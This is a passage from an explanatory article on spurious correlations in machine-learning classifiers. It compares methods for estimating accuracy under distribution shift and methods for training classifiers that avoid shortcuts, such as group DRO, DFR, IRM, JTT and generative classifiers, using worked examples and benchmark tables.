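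Another approach is to train several models and measure how often they disagree, which requires no labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) builds on an earlier finding that, on in-distribution data, two networks trained from different random starting points disagree about as often as each of them makes mistakes, provided that their combined predictions are calibrated. Their disagreement rate can therefore be used to estimate their error rate.

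This works only if the models make different mistakes. Two models that both rely on the director's name would label as positive all 500 new reviews that contain it, so they would agree on every one and be wrong on 400. A model that used the name and a model that used only tone would disagree on 68% of these reviews, up from 26% before the poor films. That increase would be a useful warning, although it wouldn't show which model was right. Before the poor films, the model that used the name was right more often when the two disagreed.

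### Accuracy on the line

People often choose the model that does best on the old data and expect it to do best on the new data, without estimating its accuracy there directly. Miller, Taori and colleagues tested this expectation in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) with more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They trained each model on one distribution, measured its accuracy on held-out data from that distribution and on data from another, and plotted the two accuracies against each other on a probit scale, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%.

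On many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a rising line. R², which is 1 for a perfect line, was 0.997 for 1,060 models tested on a new version of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. It was 0.984 for 162 models tested on satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line. The models lost accuracy on the new data, but those that were more accurate on the original data generally remained more accurate on the new data.

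*Agreement-on-the-Line* uses this pattern. Where accuracy follows a line, agreement between pairs of models tends to follow nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so one can fit the line to agreement and use it to estimate accuracy on the new data from accuracy on the old.

Many researchers took accuracy on the line as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. A harmful shortcut raises accuracy on old data and lowers it on new data. If models differed mainly in how much they used such shortcuts, the line relating the two accuracies would slope downwards.

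But the line can also rise when every model uses the same shortcut. Suppose several classifiers label every review with the director's name positive but differ in how well they read tone. On the other 95% of reviews, their accuracy ranges from 60% to 85%. Their overall accuracy then ranges from 61.5% to 85.3% before the poor films and from 58.0% to 81.8% after. Each loses 3.5 points, so their order stays the same, yet they all mislabel every negative review that contains the name.

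Miller and colleagues found exceptions too. On Camelyon17, the tumour images from different hospitals, models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove the spread. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows how the relationship between old and new accuracy can reverse. In its experiments on digits with colour as a spurious feature, accuracy on the old and new data rose together when few training labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, the models that did better on the old data did worse on the new. The reversal occurred only if training continued until the models fitted the wrong labels.

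### Subsets where better models do worse

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that a rising line for a whole test set can hide a falling line for a large part of it. Their method, OODSelect, looks for such a part:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the old data and measure each one's accuracy on held-out old data.
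2. Record which of the new examples each model gets right. This requires labels for all of them.
3. Choose a subset of a given size on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with accuracy on the old data. Checking every subset would take too long, so the method gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent.
4. Measure the correlation on models that played no part in choosing the subset.

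The table shows the largest reported subsets with a Pearson correlation of −0.3 or below. Pearson correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line, from 1 for a rising line to −1 for a falling one. A few unusual models affect Spearman's rank correlation less than they affect Pearson correlation.

| New data | Share in the subset | Pearson, all new data | Pearson, subset | Spearman, subset |
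|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 47% | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS (photographs from another collection) | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife at another location) | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS (sketches) | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

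Salaudeen and colleagues write that using ranks doesn't change their conclusions. That holds for most of the table, but not for PACS or for hospital 5, where the rank correlation in the subset is positive. For hospital 5, the largest subset with both correlations below −0.3 contains about 10% of the images, not 41%.

In the most striking case, models learned to detect abnormal findings in chest X-rays from four public collections and were then tested on 71,433 X-rays from a different hospital. Across all the new X-rays, models that did better on the old data also did better on the new data. On a subset of 55,000, the models that had done better before tended to do worse than the others. On a subset of 50,000, the Pearson correlation between performance on the old and new data was −0.83.

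In MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an article from the researchers' own department, co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi says that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The correlations support a weaker claim, that better models tended to do worse on the subset. They don't show that the best model did worst there, or how much its accuracy fell. For average accuracy at the new hospital to rise with accuracy on the old data, the better models' gains on the remaining 23% of X-rays must outweigh their losses on the 77% in the subset, so the gains per X-ray must be more than three times as large as the losses.

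### Does the selection create the pattern?

Picking examples to make a correlation negative will work to some extent even on random data. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore tested the subsets on models that weren't used to choose them. In a stricter check, they chose the subsets with some families of neural network and tested them on different families. The negative correlations weakened but didn't disappear. Random subsets of the same size kept the positive correlation. These checks make it unlikely that the pattern is a chance result of the particular models used.

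They don't show that spurious correlations caused it. Wrong labels in the test data could have a similar effect, because a better model would more often give the true answer and be marked wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues report a correlation near zero on the examples that models most often got wrong, and take this as evidence that difficulty and label errors don't explain the result. This comparison is weak for small subsets, because if every model gets every example wrong, accuracy doesn't vary and no correlation can appear.

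Results from vision-language models are better evidence against label errors as the main cause. The researchers tested these models without further training and found a positive correlation on the selected examples, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. If wrong labels were the main cause, better vision-language models should do worse on these examples too. The reversal therefore seems to depend on what the other models learned from the old data, as it would if they relied on a shortcut. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against concluding that vision-language models are robust, since the old and new data may both be unfamiliar to them, or may both have been in their training data.

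It is also unclear what the selected examples have in common. In one X-ray subset, 68% of the examples had a condition affecting the lining of the lungs, compared with 61% in the full set. That difference is statistically significant but far too small to define the subset. Language models' descriptions of the selected photographs, such as "extreme weather conditions", were inconsistent. A stronger test would be to define a subset by a rule that doesn't depend on the models' errors, then apply that rule to new patients.

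Salaudeen and colleagues say in their preprint that the rising line is "often" an artifact of combining different kinds of examples. In the abstract of the published version, they say it "can be", which fits the evidence better.

### Where accuracy predictors fail

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ten methods for predicting accuracy without labels, using 1,444 models and 29 datasets. For each dataset, they ranked the models by predicted and by true accuracy and calculated the Spearman correlation between the rankings. They counted a method as effective if the correlation exceeded 0.7. These are some of the results:

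| New data | ATC | Agreement | Effective methods (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial distortions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| NICO++ (objects in different settings) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| CivilComments | 0.81 | 0.82 | 3 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1 |
| CelebA, worst group | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| CheXpert, worst group | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

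The methods worked best on artificial distortions, the shifts that earlier studies had used most. They did worst on the three tests that consist only of the group on which a shortcut misleads the classifier, such as waterbirds on land. Several correlations between predicted and actual accuracy were strongly negative on these tests, so the model with the highest predicted accuracy could be one of the worst. Yu and colleagues suggest that this happens because the models are overconfident. Models trained on CelebA, for example, often classify blond men as not blond, and do so with high confidence.

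Each of these three test sets also contains only one class, which could itself make the methods fail, because some of them assume that the class shares change little. To check this, Yu and colleagues tested five methods that don't need a mixture of classes on single classes from PACS, such as dogs or guitars. The average correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79, so testing on one class needn't make these methods fail. This supports their view that spurious correlations play a key part, but PACS differs from the three tests in other ways. A closer comparison would use the Waterbirds groups whose backgrounds don't mislead the classifier. The results for the three tests also come from only 30 models each, and the CelebA test has just 180 pictures.

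### What a few labels can settle

Labeling a few new reviews can reveal what these methods miss, if people choose the right ones. If people label ten new reviews that name the director, the classifier would get five or fewer right only 0.2% of the time if it were still 90% accurate on such reviews, but 99% of the time at its true accuracy of 20%.

Choosing reviews at random is much less efficient, because it takes about 200 labels to include ten reviews with the name. Using only overall accuracy would take about 580 labels before the fall of 3.5 points equalled two standard errors, and it still wouldn't show where the errors were.

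To sample by group, someone must suspect the group and be able to recognize its members from the input alone. One can pick out reviews that contain the director's name, but someone must label them to find the negative ones. The searches for shortcuts described above can suggest groups to check. Checking 20 names with ten labels each would take 200 labels. If the classifier were still 90% accurate on reviews containing each name, the chance of any false alarm would be about 3%.

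When nobody suspects a particular shortcut, Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, then labelling the examples it most confidently identifies as new. In their experiments, this distinguished harmful shifts from harmless ones with labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the new examples. In the director example, it would pick out complaining reviews that name the director, and the film-review classifier now gets only 6% of those right. Such a sample reveals the problem but overstates the overall loss of accuracy. Estimating overall accuracy requires labels from every group, with each group's result weighted by its share of the new data.

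With labels, we can also tell which of the two changes happened, which we could not do from the features. Among ten complaining reviews with the director's name, about seven would be positive if the fans had only become pickier, and probably none or one if the films were bad. Importance weights can correct for pickier fans but not for bad films.

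## Can a classifier be trained not to depend on shortcuts?

The training data alone can't show which correlations are spurious, so most methods for preventing shortcuts require extra information. This might be a record of which examples contain the suspected feature, a record of where each example came from, or a set of edited examples. A few methods use none of these and instead rely on an assumption about how classifiers learn shortcuts.

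### Balancing the groups

If someone has recorded which reviews name the director, the simplest remedy is to make the four groups of label and name count equally in training. The smallest group, negative reviews that name the director, has 50 reviews. One can draw 50 reviews from each group and discard the other 9,800, or keep them all and give each negative review with the name 99 times the weight of a negative review without it (4,950/50). In both cases, half the reviews that name the director are positive, after any weighting, so the name no longer helps predict the label. The best rule is then to predict the label from the tone, which is right 80% of the time in every group.

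The second option is a form of importance weighting, so its effect can fade when a large network trains for a long time.

### Minimizing the worst group's loss

Equal weights may not be enough if one group is harder to learn than the others. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) instead looks for the classifier whose worst group has the lowest loss:

minimize over w: max over g of L_g(w)

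where L_g is the average loss in group g. Sagawa and colleagues, who made the Waterbirds test, gave an algorithm for training neural networks this way. In simplified form, it gives each group a weight q_g, starting with equal weights, and repeats two steps:

1. Multiply each q_g by e^(ηL_g), where η is a step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
2. Change the network's parameters to reduce the weighted loss, Σ q_g L_g.

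In the director example, the rule that uses the name has a loss of 1.66 on negative reviews with the name and 0.10 on positive ones. On reviews without the name, its losses are 0.53 for positive and 0.47 for negative ones. With η = 1, a single update raises the weight of the negative reviews with the name from 25% to 55%. (Practical step sizes are much smaller.)

Group DRO has little effect on a network that can fit every training example, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. On CelebA, the hair-colour test, group DRO with ordinary settings had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%, the same as ERM. With a strong penalty on large weights, group DRO reached 86.7%, while ERM with the same penalty reached 37.8%. Stopping training early had a similar effect.

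Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. On Waterbirds, the gap was 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant to tune. With C = 2, this adds 0.28 to the loss of a group of 50 examples and 0.03 to the loss of a group of 4,950. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

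They then compared ERM, balancing and group DRO, tuning each for the best worst-group accuracy on validation data:

| Test | ERM: average / worst group | Balanced groups: average / worst group | Group DRO: average / worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

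On the two image tests, balancing produced most of the improvement. On MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, balancing did slightly worse than ERM, and group DRO did 11 points better than ERM. Bell and colleagues concluded that MultiNLI's low worst-group accuracy has little to do with a shortcut, but these results complicate that conclusion because it was based on a model with reweighted groups.

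### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, propose a method that needs group labels for only a small dataset. They argue that ordinary training usually does teach a network to detect the core features, but that the network's last layer gives them too little weight. The last layer is essentially a logistic regression on features computed by the earlier layers, so one can replace it without retraining the rest. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), works as follows:

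1. Train the whole network with ERM.
2. Run a small dataset with equal-sized groups through the network, and record the features that reach the last layer.
3. Fit a new logistic regression to those features and use it as the last layer.

The classifier in the director example has only a last layer. Refitting it on equal numbers of reviews from each group would leave the weight of tone at about 1.39 and reduce the weight of the name from 2.28 to about zero.

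DFR is fast, but it can't help if the earlier layers never learned to detect the core feature. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) investigates this by looking at which parts of a picture activate individual neurons just before the last layer. The balanced dataset should also consist of examples that the network hasn't trained on, since it may have memorized its training examples.

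### Learning from several environments

Sometimes nobody has recorded a suspected shortcut, but the data come from several known websites, hospitals or years. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses these environments to look for stable relations. It divides the classifier into a representation Φ, which extracts features from the input, and a classifier w, which makes predictions from them:

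minimize over Φ and w: Σ R_e(w∘Φ)

subject to w being the best classifier on top of Φ in every environment e

Here R_e is the average loss in environment e. The constraint is hard to enforce in practice, so IRM adds a penalty that measures how much rescaling the classifier's output would reduce the loss in each environment.

In the earlier example with a cause x₁ and an effect x₂ of the quantity y, the best weight for predicting y from x₁ alone is 1 in both environments. The best weight for predicting y from x₂ alone is 20/21 ≈ 0.952 where s = 10 and 40/41 ≈ 0.976 where s = 20, so x₂ violates the constraint. But the difference is small, so detecting it would take a lot of data.

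IRM can also fail with unlimited data if there are too few environments. Suppose reviews come from two websites, and y is the reviewer's opinion, with mean 0 and variance 1 on both. Two spurious features, the director's reputation and the lead actor's, are related to y as follows, with independent noise of variance 1 in each:

| | Website 1 | Website 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Director | 2y + noise | y + noise |
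| Actor | y + noise | 2y + noise |
| Sum of the two | 3y + noise | 3y + noise |

Neither reputation has a stable relation to y, but their sum does, so a representation that includes the sum satisfies IRM's constraint. If the core feature is y plus noise of variance 1, the sum predicts y better than the core feature does, with a mean squared error of 0.18 rather than 0.50. IRM would therefore use the sum. On a new website where people dislike both the director and the actor, the predictions could have the wrong sign. Adding a third training website where both reputations equal y + noise would show that the sum is unstable, because there it would be 2y + noise.

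Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski proved a more general result in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021). In their linear model, IRM is guaranteed to find the stable features only if there are more environments than spurious features. Otherwise, a classifier that relies on spurious features can satisfy the constraint and have a lower training loss. For nonlinear models, they showed that a classifier can make the practical penalty very small and still behave like ERM on data that differ enough from the training environments. Film reviews contain thousands of names, so the linear result suggests that comparing a few websites can't rule out all the shortcuts.

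### Training on edited examples

Human editors can add information that the training environments lack. Kaushik and colleagues' edited film reviews, described above as a test, can also serve as training data. Suppose "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" is a positive training example, and an editor adds "Spielberg's new film is tedious" as a negative one. In logistic regression with all weights at zero and a step size of 0.1, the pair raises the weight of "brilliant" by 0.05 and lowers that of "tedious" by 0.05. The weight of "Spielberg" doesn't change, because the increase from one sentence cancels the decrease from the other.

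Every word that the editor leaves unchanged appears equally often with both labels, so the editor doesn't have to know that "Spielberg" is a shortcut. But the method takes a lot of work, and editors can introduce new shortcuts. If they usually turn praise into criticism by inserting "not", a classifier may learn to treat "not" as a sign of a negative review.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), one of the methods that Delzer and Bender tested, automates the editing of pictures:

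1. A program edits a training picture to reverse the classifier's answer, as in the earlier test of the smile classifier.
2. A teacher, such as a human expert, decides whether the correct label has really changed.
3. If it hasn't, the edited picture joins the training set with its original label.
4. The classifier trains further on the enlarged set.

The picture in which only the watermark became bolder would therefore become a new training example of an unsmiling face with a bold watermark. This adds to the minority group, even if the original data contained no such pictures. CFKD doesn't require group labels, but it needs a teacher who doesn't make the same mistakes as the classifier.

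### Training twice

A classifier's mistakes can also help to identify the minority-group examples, since a shortcut fails on them. *Just Train Twice* (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains a model with ERM, lists the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second model that counts each of them λ times. JTT doesn't need group labels for the training set.

In the director example, the ERM model gets 1,950 of its 10,000 training reviews wrong, so JTT increases the weight of all 1,950. Only 50 of these are negative reviews that name the director. The other 1,900 don't name the director and have a misleading tone.

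Whether this helps depends on λ. Among complaining reviews with the name, 90 are positive and 40 are negative, so the second model will label them negative only if 40λ is greater than 90, which means λ must exceed 2.25. Among praising reviews without the name, 3,640 are positive and 990 are negative, so the model will label them positive only if λ is below about 3.7. With λ = 3, the model follows the tone and scores 80% in every group. With λ = 5, it correctly labels only 20% of the reviews without the name.

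Choosing the right value of λ requires a validation set with group labels, which is how people usually tune JTT. The reviews in an ordinary validation set would resemble the training data, on which plain ERM scores 80.5% and JTT with λ = 3 scores 80%, so no one would choose λ = 3 based on that set.

Fazla and Hashemi propose a method that doesn't use group labels even for validation. It trains one network to rely on the easiest features and a second to learn what the first one misses. It then uses the two networks' losses to select 10% of the training data, favouring examples that the easy features get wrong. ERM on this subset produces the final classifier. Their comparison of worst-group accuracy shows which group labels each method needs:

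| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, balanced classes | None | 81.2% | 56.6% | 66.0% |
| ERM, balanced groups | Training and validation | 90.0% | 81.5% | 74.5% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 58.7% | 71.3% |
| DFR | Validation | 92.1% | 74.2% | 77.5% |
| JTT | Validation | 86.0% | 74.0% | Not reported |
| Selected 10% | None | 91.9% | 83.4% | 84.3% |

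The selection method did very well for one that needs no group labels. Many of the other results on Waterbirds and coloured digits come from earlier papers, so differences of a few points on those datasets mean little. On UrbanCars, where Fazla and Hashemi ran all the methods themselves, a random 10% of the data with equal-sized groups gave 84.0%, almost the same as their selection. Their method may therefore work mainly by finding a reasonably balanced subset.

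### Generative classifiers

The classifiers described so far are discriminative, which means that they model P(y|x), the probability of each label given the input. A generative classifier models P(x|y), what the inputs in each class look like, and uses Bayes' rule to choose the label with the largest value of

P(x|y)P(y)

Li and colleagues argue that generative classifiers rely less on shortcuts because they avoid gradient starvation. A generative classifier has to account for the whole input, so it keeps learning about the core features even from examples that a shortcut already fits. In their experiment on online comments, the majority group soon contributed almost nothing to the discriminative model's training, but it continued to contribute to the generative model's.

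For text, they train a language model on comments that each start with a marker for the comment's class. To classify a new comment, they choose the class whose marker makes the comment more probable under the model. For pictures, they use a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures of a given class. They add random noise to a new picture and have the model predict that noise for each class. After repeating this with 100 samples of noise, they choose the class with the smallest average error.

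A generative classifier doesn't help if the shortcut adds information. If a generative and a discriminative classifier both learn the true probabilities, they give the same answers, so both would give a positive label to a complaining review that names the director. A generative classifier can have an advantage only when training a discriminative one would lead to the wrong rule.

Li and colleagues' simplified example shows when this happens. The core feature is the label, +1 or −1, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.15. The spurious feature is +B or −B and agrees with the label 90% of the time. Their generative classifier, linear discriminant analysis, describes each class with a bell curve. With plenty of data, the weight of each feature is the difference between its two class averages, divided by its variance within a class:

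core weight = 2/0.15² = 89

spurious weight = 1.6B/0.36B² = 4.4/B

The spurious feature's value is B or −B, and it adds 4.4 to the generative classifier's score or subtracts 4.4 from it, however large B is. The core feature contributes about 89, so the classifier almost ignores the shortcut. A max-margin classifier relies more on a shortcut with larger values, as in Puli and colleagues' experiment.

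If the core noise rises to 0.6, the core weight falls to 5.6. The classifier is then right on only 63% of minority examples, although a classifier using only the core feature would be right on 95%. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the generative classifier also did better than logistic regression on the minority group when the noise was lower and worse when it was higher.

### The comparison on five benchmarks

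Li and colleagues trained and selected all their classifiers in the same way as the ERM networks described earlier, from scratch and without group labels. Without those labels, DFR amounts to balancing the classes. These are the accuracies after the shift, for the worst group or, in the case of Camelyon17, for a new hospital:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Camelyon17 | FMoW (satellite images) | CivilComments |
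|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 32.2% | 50.5% | 78.3% | 27.5% | 53.3% |
| JTT | 32.9% | 42.1% | 65.8% | 31.8% | 55.6% |
| DFR without group labels | 31.6% | 68.9% | 78.3% | 26.1% | 58.1% |
| Generative | 79.4% | 69.4% | 90.8% | 35.8% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier did best on all five tests, but on CelebA it beat class balancing by only half a point. Its in-distribution accuracy was also higher than ERM's on Waterbirds (96.8% against 88.8%), Camelyon17 and FMoW.

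On CivilComments, in-distribution accuracy fell from 90.6% with ERM to 79.8% with the generative classifier. Labelling every comment non-toxic would be right almost 89% of the time, so the generative classifier evidently labels many harmless comments as toxic. This can raise worst-group accuracy if the worst group consists of toxic comments, even if the classifier relies on mentions of identity as much as the ERM classifier does.

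Outside data partly explains the 47-point improvement on Waterbirds. The diffusion model works on a compressed version of each picture, and the network that compresses the pictures was trained on other data. When Li and colleagues replaced that network with a simple method fitted only to Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, still almost 30 points above ERM. On Camelyon17, the same replacement raised accuracy from 90.8% to 93.8%, so outside data can't explain the advantage in general.

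Model size doesn't explain the difference either. The diffusion model had 395 million parameters and the smallest discriminative image network had 26 million, but enlarging the discriminative networks didn't help. On CivilComments, Li and colleagues also trained the same language model in three ways, changing only what it predicted. Worst-group accuracy was 35.7% when it predicted the label from the text, 35.4% when it predicted the text and then the label, and 61.4% when it predicted the text from the label.

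Still, 79.4% on Waterbirds is lower than the results of Group DRO and DFR, which exceed 90% with pretrained networks and group labels. Generative classification also requires 200 runs of the diffusion model for each picture in a two-class task, an amount of computation that Li and colleagues call impractically high.

### A conflicting result for text

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that a model that has to account for the whole input must also learn the input's spurious features. In artificial tasks like the one above, they compared small discriminative and generative neural networks of almost equal size. The discriminative networks had consistently higher worst-group accuracy, and adding irrelevant features hurt the generative networks much more.

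They also rewrote sentences from film reviews so that most positive ones used young people's slang and most negative ones sounded like Shakespeare. When style matched sentiment in 90% of the training sentences, BERT and a generative version of GPT-2 both averaged about 90% accuracy, but worst-group accuracy was about 27% for BERT and close to zero for GPT-2.

Generative models may do badly here because they count the same evidence more than once. Suppose "Steven" and "Spielberg" always occur together and are nine times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. Together they should multiply the odds of a positive review by 9, but a model that treats them as independent multiplies the odds by 81. A good language model is less prone to this because it predicts each word from the words before it. But style affects almost every word of a sentence, so even small errors can add up.

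On CivilComments, Kasa and colleagues compared models of different sizes. They included a "pseudo-generative" version of GPT-2, which learns to predict the text and then the label:

| Model | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, medium | 91.7% | 43.3% |
| Generative GPT-2, medium | 89.7% | 27.1% |
| Pseudo-generative GPT-2, medium | 91.6% | 52.9% |
| BERT, pretrained | 93.0% | 44.8% |
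| Generative GPT-2, pretrained | 88.3% | 32.8% |
| Pseudo-generative GPT-2, pretrained | 92.5% | 40.6% |

The smallest generative model had a worst-group accuracy of zero, which Kasa and colleagues describe as complete failure on the hardest group. But its average accuracy and F1 score were the same as those of a classifier that labels every comment non-toxic. It had probably learned almost nothing, so its result isn't evidence that it relied on a shortcut.

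Li and colleagues got their best results on this dataset from the generative model and no benefit from predicting the text before the label. Much of their disagreement with Kasa and colleagues may come from how each team selected its models. Li and colleagues counted both classes equally, and their generative classifier had high worst-group accuracy but low average accuracy. Kasa and colleagues used a score that favours the common class, and their generative models had high average accuracy but low worst-group accuracy. To separate the effect of the training method from that of the selection score, one would have to compare worst-group accuracy at the same average accuracy.

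The evidence from small artificial tasks is better controlled but also conflicting, so we can't assume that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts in text. The case for them is stronger for images, where Li and colleagues found large improvements on two quite different tests.

### When the minority group has eight examples

Many published results come from datasets with dozens or hundreds of minority examples. Delzer and Bender tested five methods on the nine datasets they had used for SpRAy. In eight of these, each minority group had only eight training images and two validation images. They trained a network with ERM on each dataset, then tried to correct the network.

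The comparison included DFR, group DRO, CFKD and two methods that estimate which direction in the network's internal representation corresponds to the shortcut. One of these two removes that direction by projection, and the other penalizes the network for responding to it. The table shows accuracy on six of the datasets, averaged with equal weight over the four groups. All methods except CFKD had access to the true group labels.

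| Task and shortcut | Before | DFR | Group DRO | Projection | Penalty | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square, background | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smile, watermark | 59.4% | 58.2% | 64.0% | 65.6% | 80.5% | 86.6% |
| Blond hair, gender | 76.2% | 76.9% | 77.2% | 77.1% | 78.6% | 87.2% |
| Tumour, hospital (two minority groups) | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
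| Tumour, hospital (one minority group) | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Maturity of an ovarian follicle, size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD did best on six of the nine datasets, but it had an advantage over the other methods: its teacher, standing in for a human expert, was a network trained on balanced data. The result shows how useful an expert's judgement can be, but not that CFKD makes better use of the same information. CFKD also failed to help on one of the tumour datasets, and Delzer and Bender couldn't find out why.

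DFR was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse training images. Delzer and Bender didn't set aside new examples for it, so that every method would have the same data. On most of the datasets, DFR had 32 images, and the network usually classified all of them correctly already, which left almost no error to learn from. On the follicle dataset, DFR had 372 images. The network classified 81.6% of them correctly, and accuracy rose by 10 points.

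### Why two validation examples mislead

Most of these methods have settings to tune, and Delzer and Bender chose those settings by average group accuracy on the validation set. With two images in a minority group, that group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Each of those two images changes the average over the four groups by 12.5 points, more than the difference between many of the methods.

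Trying more settings makes a lucky result more likely. A model that gets 30% of a minority group right has a 9% chance of classifying both of the group's validation images correctly. If someone tries 50 such models and their results are independent, the chance that at least one gets both right is 99%. A model that gets 80% of the group right has a 36% chance of getting at least one of the two images wrong.

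Choosing settings on the validation set sometimes produced a worse model. For one version of the hair-colour task, the projection worked best on the validation set when applied near the start of the network, but it worked better on the test set when applied in the middle. On the follicle dataset, changing one setting of the projection method would have raised test accuracy from 76.6% to 81.1%, but the setting with the lower test accuracy did better on the validation set. Group DRO and DFR have fewer settings, so there were fewer chances to choose a bad model by luck.

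Automatically generated group labels caused further errors. With these labels, the penalty method's accuracy on the follicle dataset fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below that of the uncorrected network. Choosing among the method's best settings was then little better than picking at random.

### Do these methods beat well-tuned standard training?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) compared many methods for generalizing to new environments, tuning each with equal effort. They found that well-tuned ERM did about as well as the others. Delzer and Bender list several other benchmark studies that report mixed results or find that ERM matches or beats specialized methods.

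On Waterbirds, the size of group DRO's improvement over ERM depends heavily on the ERM baseline. ERM's worst-group accuracy was 63.7% in Sagawa and colleagues' comparison and 81.2% in Fazla and Hashemi's. Group DRO's 91.4% is about 28 points higher than the first figure and 10 points higher than the second. Some of the reported gains of newer methods may therefore come from weak baselines.

But Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mostly tested changes such as from photographs to sketches, and measured average accuracy. Their finding doesn't mean that ERM is as good as other methods when someone has identified and recorded the shortcut. In Fazla and Hashemi's experiments, using ERM on data with balanced groups raised worst-group accuracy by 9 points on Waterbirds and 25 on the coloured digits. In Li and colleagues' comparison, where no method had group labels, JTT did better than ERM on three tests and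 worse on two. Having information about the shortcut seems to matter more than the choice of algorithm, although the selection and generative methods made some progress without group labels.

### The cost of ignoring a shortcut

Whether a remedy is worth using depends on how the data are likely to change. In Sagawa and colleagues' comparison on Waterbirds, group DRO lowered average accuracy from 97.0% to 93.5% and raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4%. Suppose a share v of the new pictures comes from ERM's worst group and the rest have the same mix as the training data. The two methods are equally accurate when

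97.0(1 − v) + 63.7v = 93.5(1 − v) + 91.4v

which gives v = 3.5/31.2, or 11%. Group DRO might do even better than 91.4% on that group, so 11% is an upper limit for the break-even point. The same calculation gives 5% for CelebA and 11% for MultiNLI. Fairly small changes in the data can therefore make group DRO the better choice even for someone who cares only about average accuracy.

Some of this drop in average accuracy comes from the method rather than from ignoring the shortcut, since a classifier that reliably recognizes the bird doesn't need the background. In Fazla and Hashemi's experiments on Waterbirds, balancing the groups instead of the classes raised worst-group accuracy by 9 points, while average accuracy stayed at about 98%. Margin-control losses, which discourage shortcuts without group labels, are also meant for tasks like this, where the classifier doesn't need the shortcut.

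When a shortcut adds information, a classifier that ignores it must lose some accuracy while the shortcut still works. A classifier that ignores the director's name is half a percentage point less accurate than one that uses it while the director's films are good, and three points more accurate after they become bad. A website that regularly labels a few reviews of each well-known director's films could keep using the name and retrain when the name no longer predicts the same thing. A company that sells a classifier to hospitals it can't monitor has more reason to give up some average accuracy, since it may not learn of a failure until after the classifier has misdiagnosed patients.
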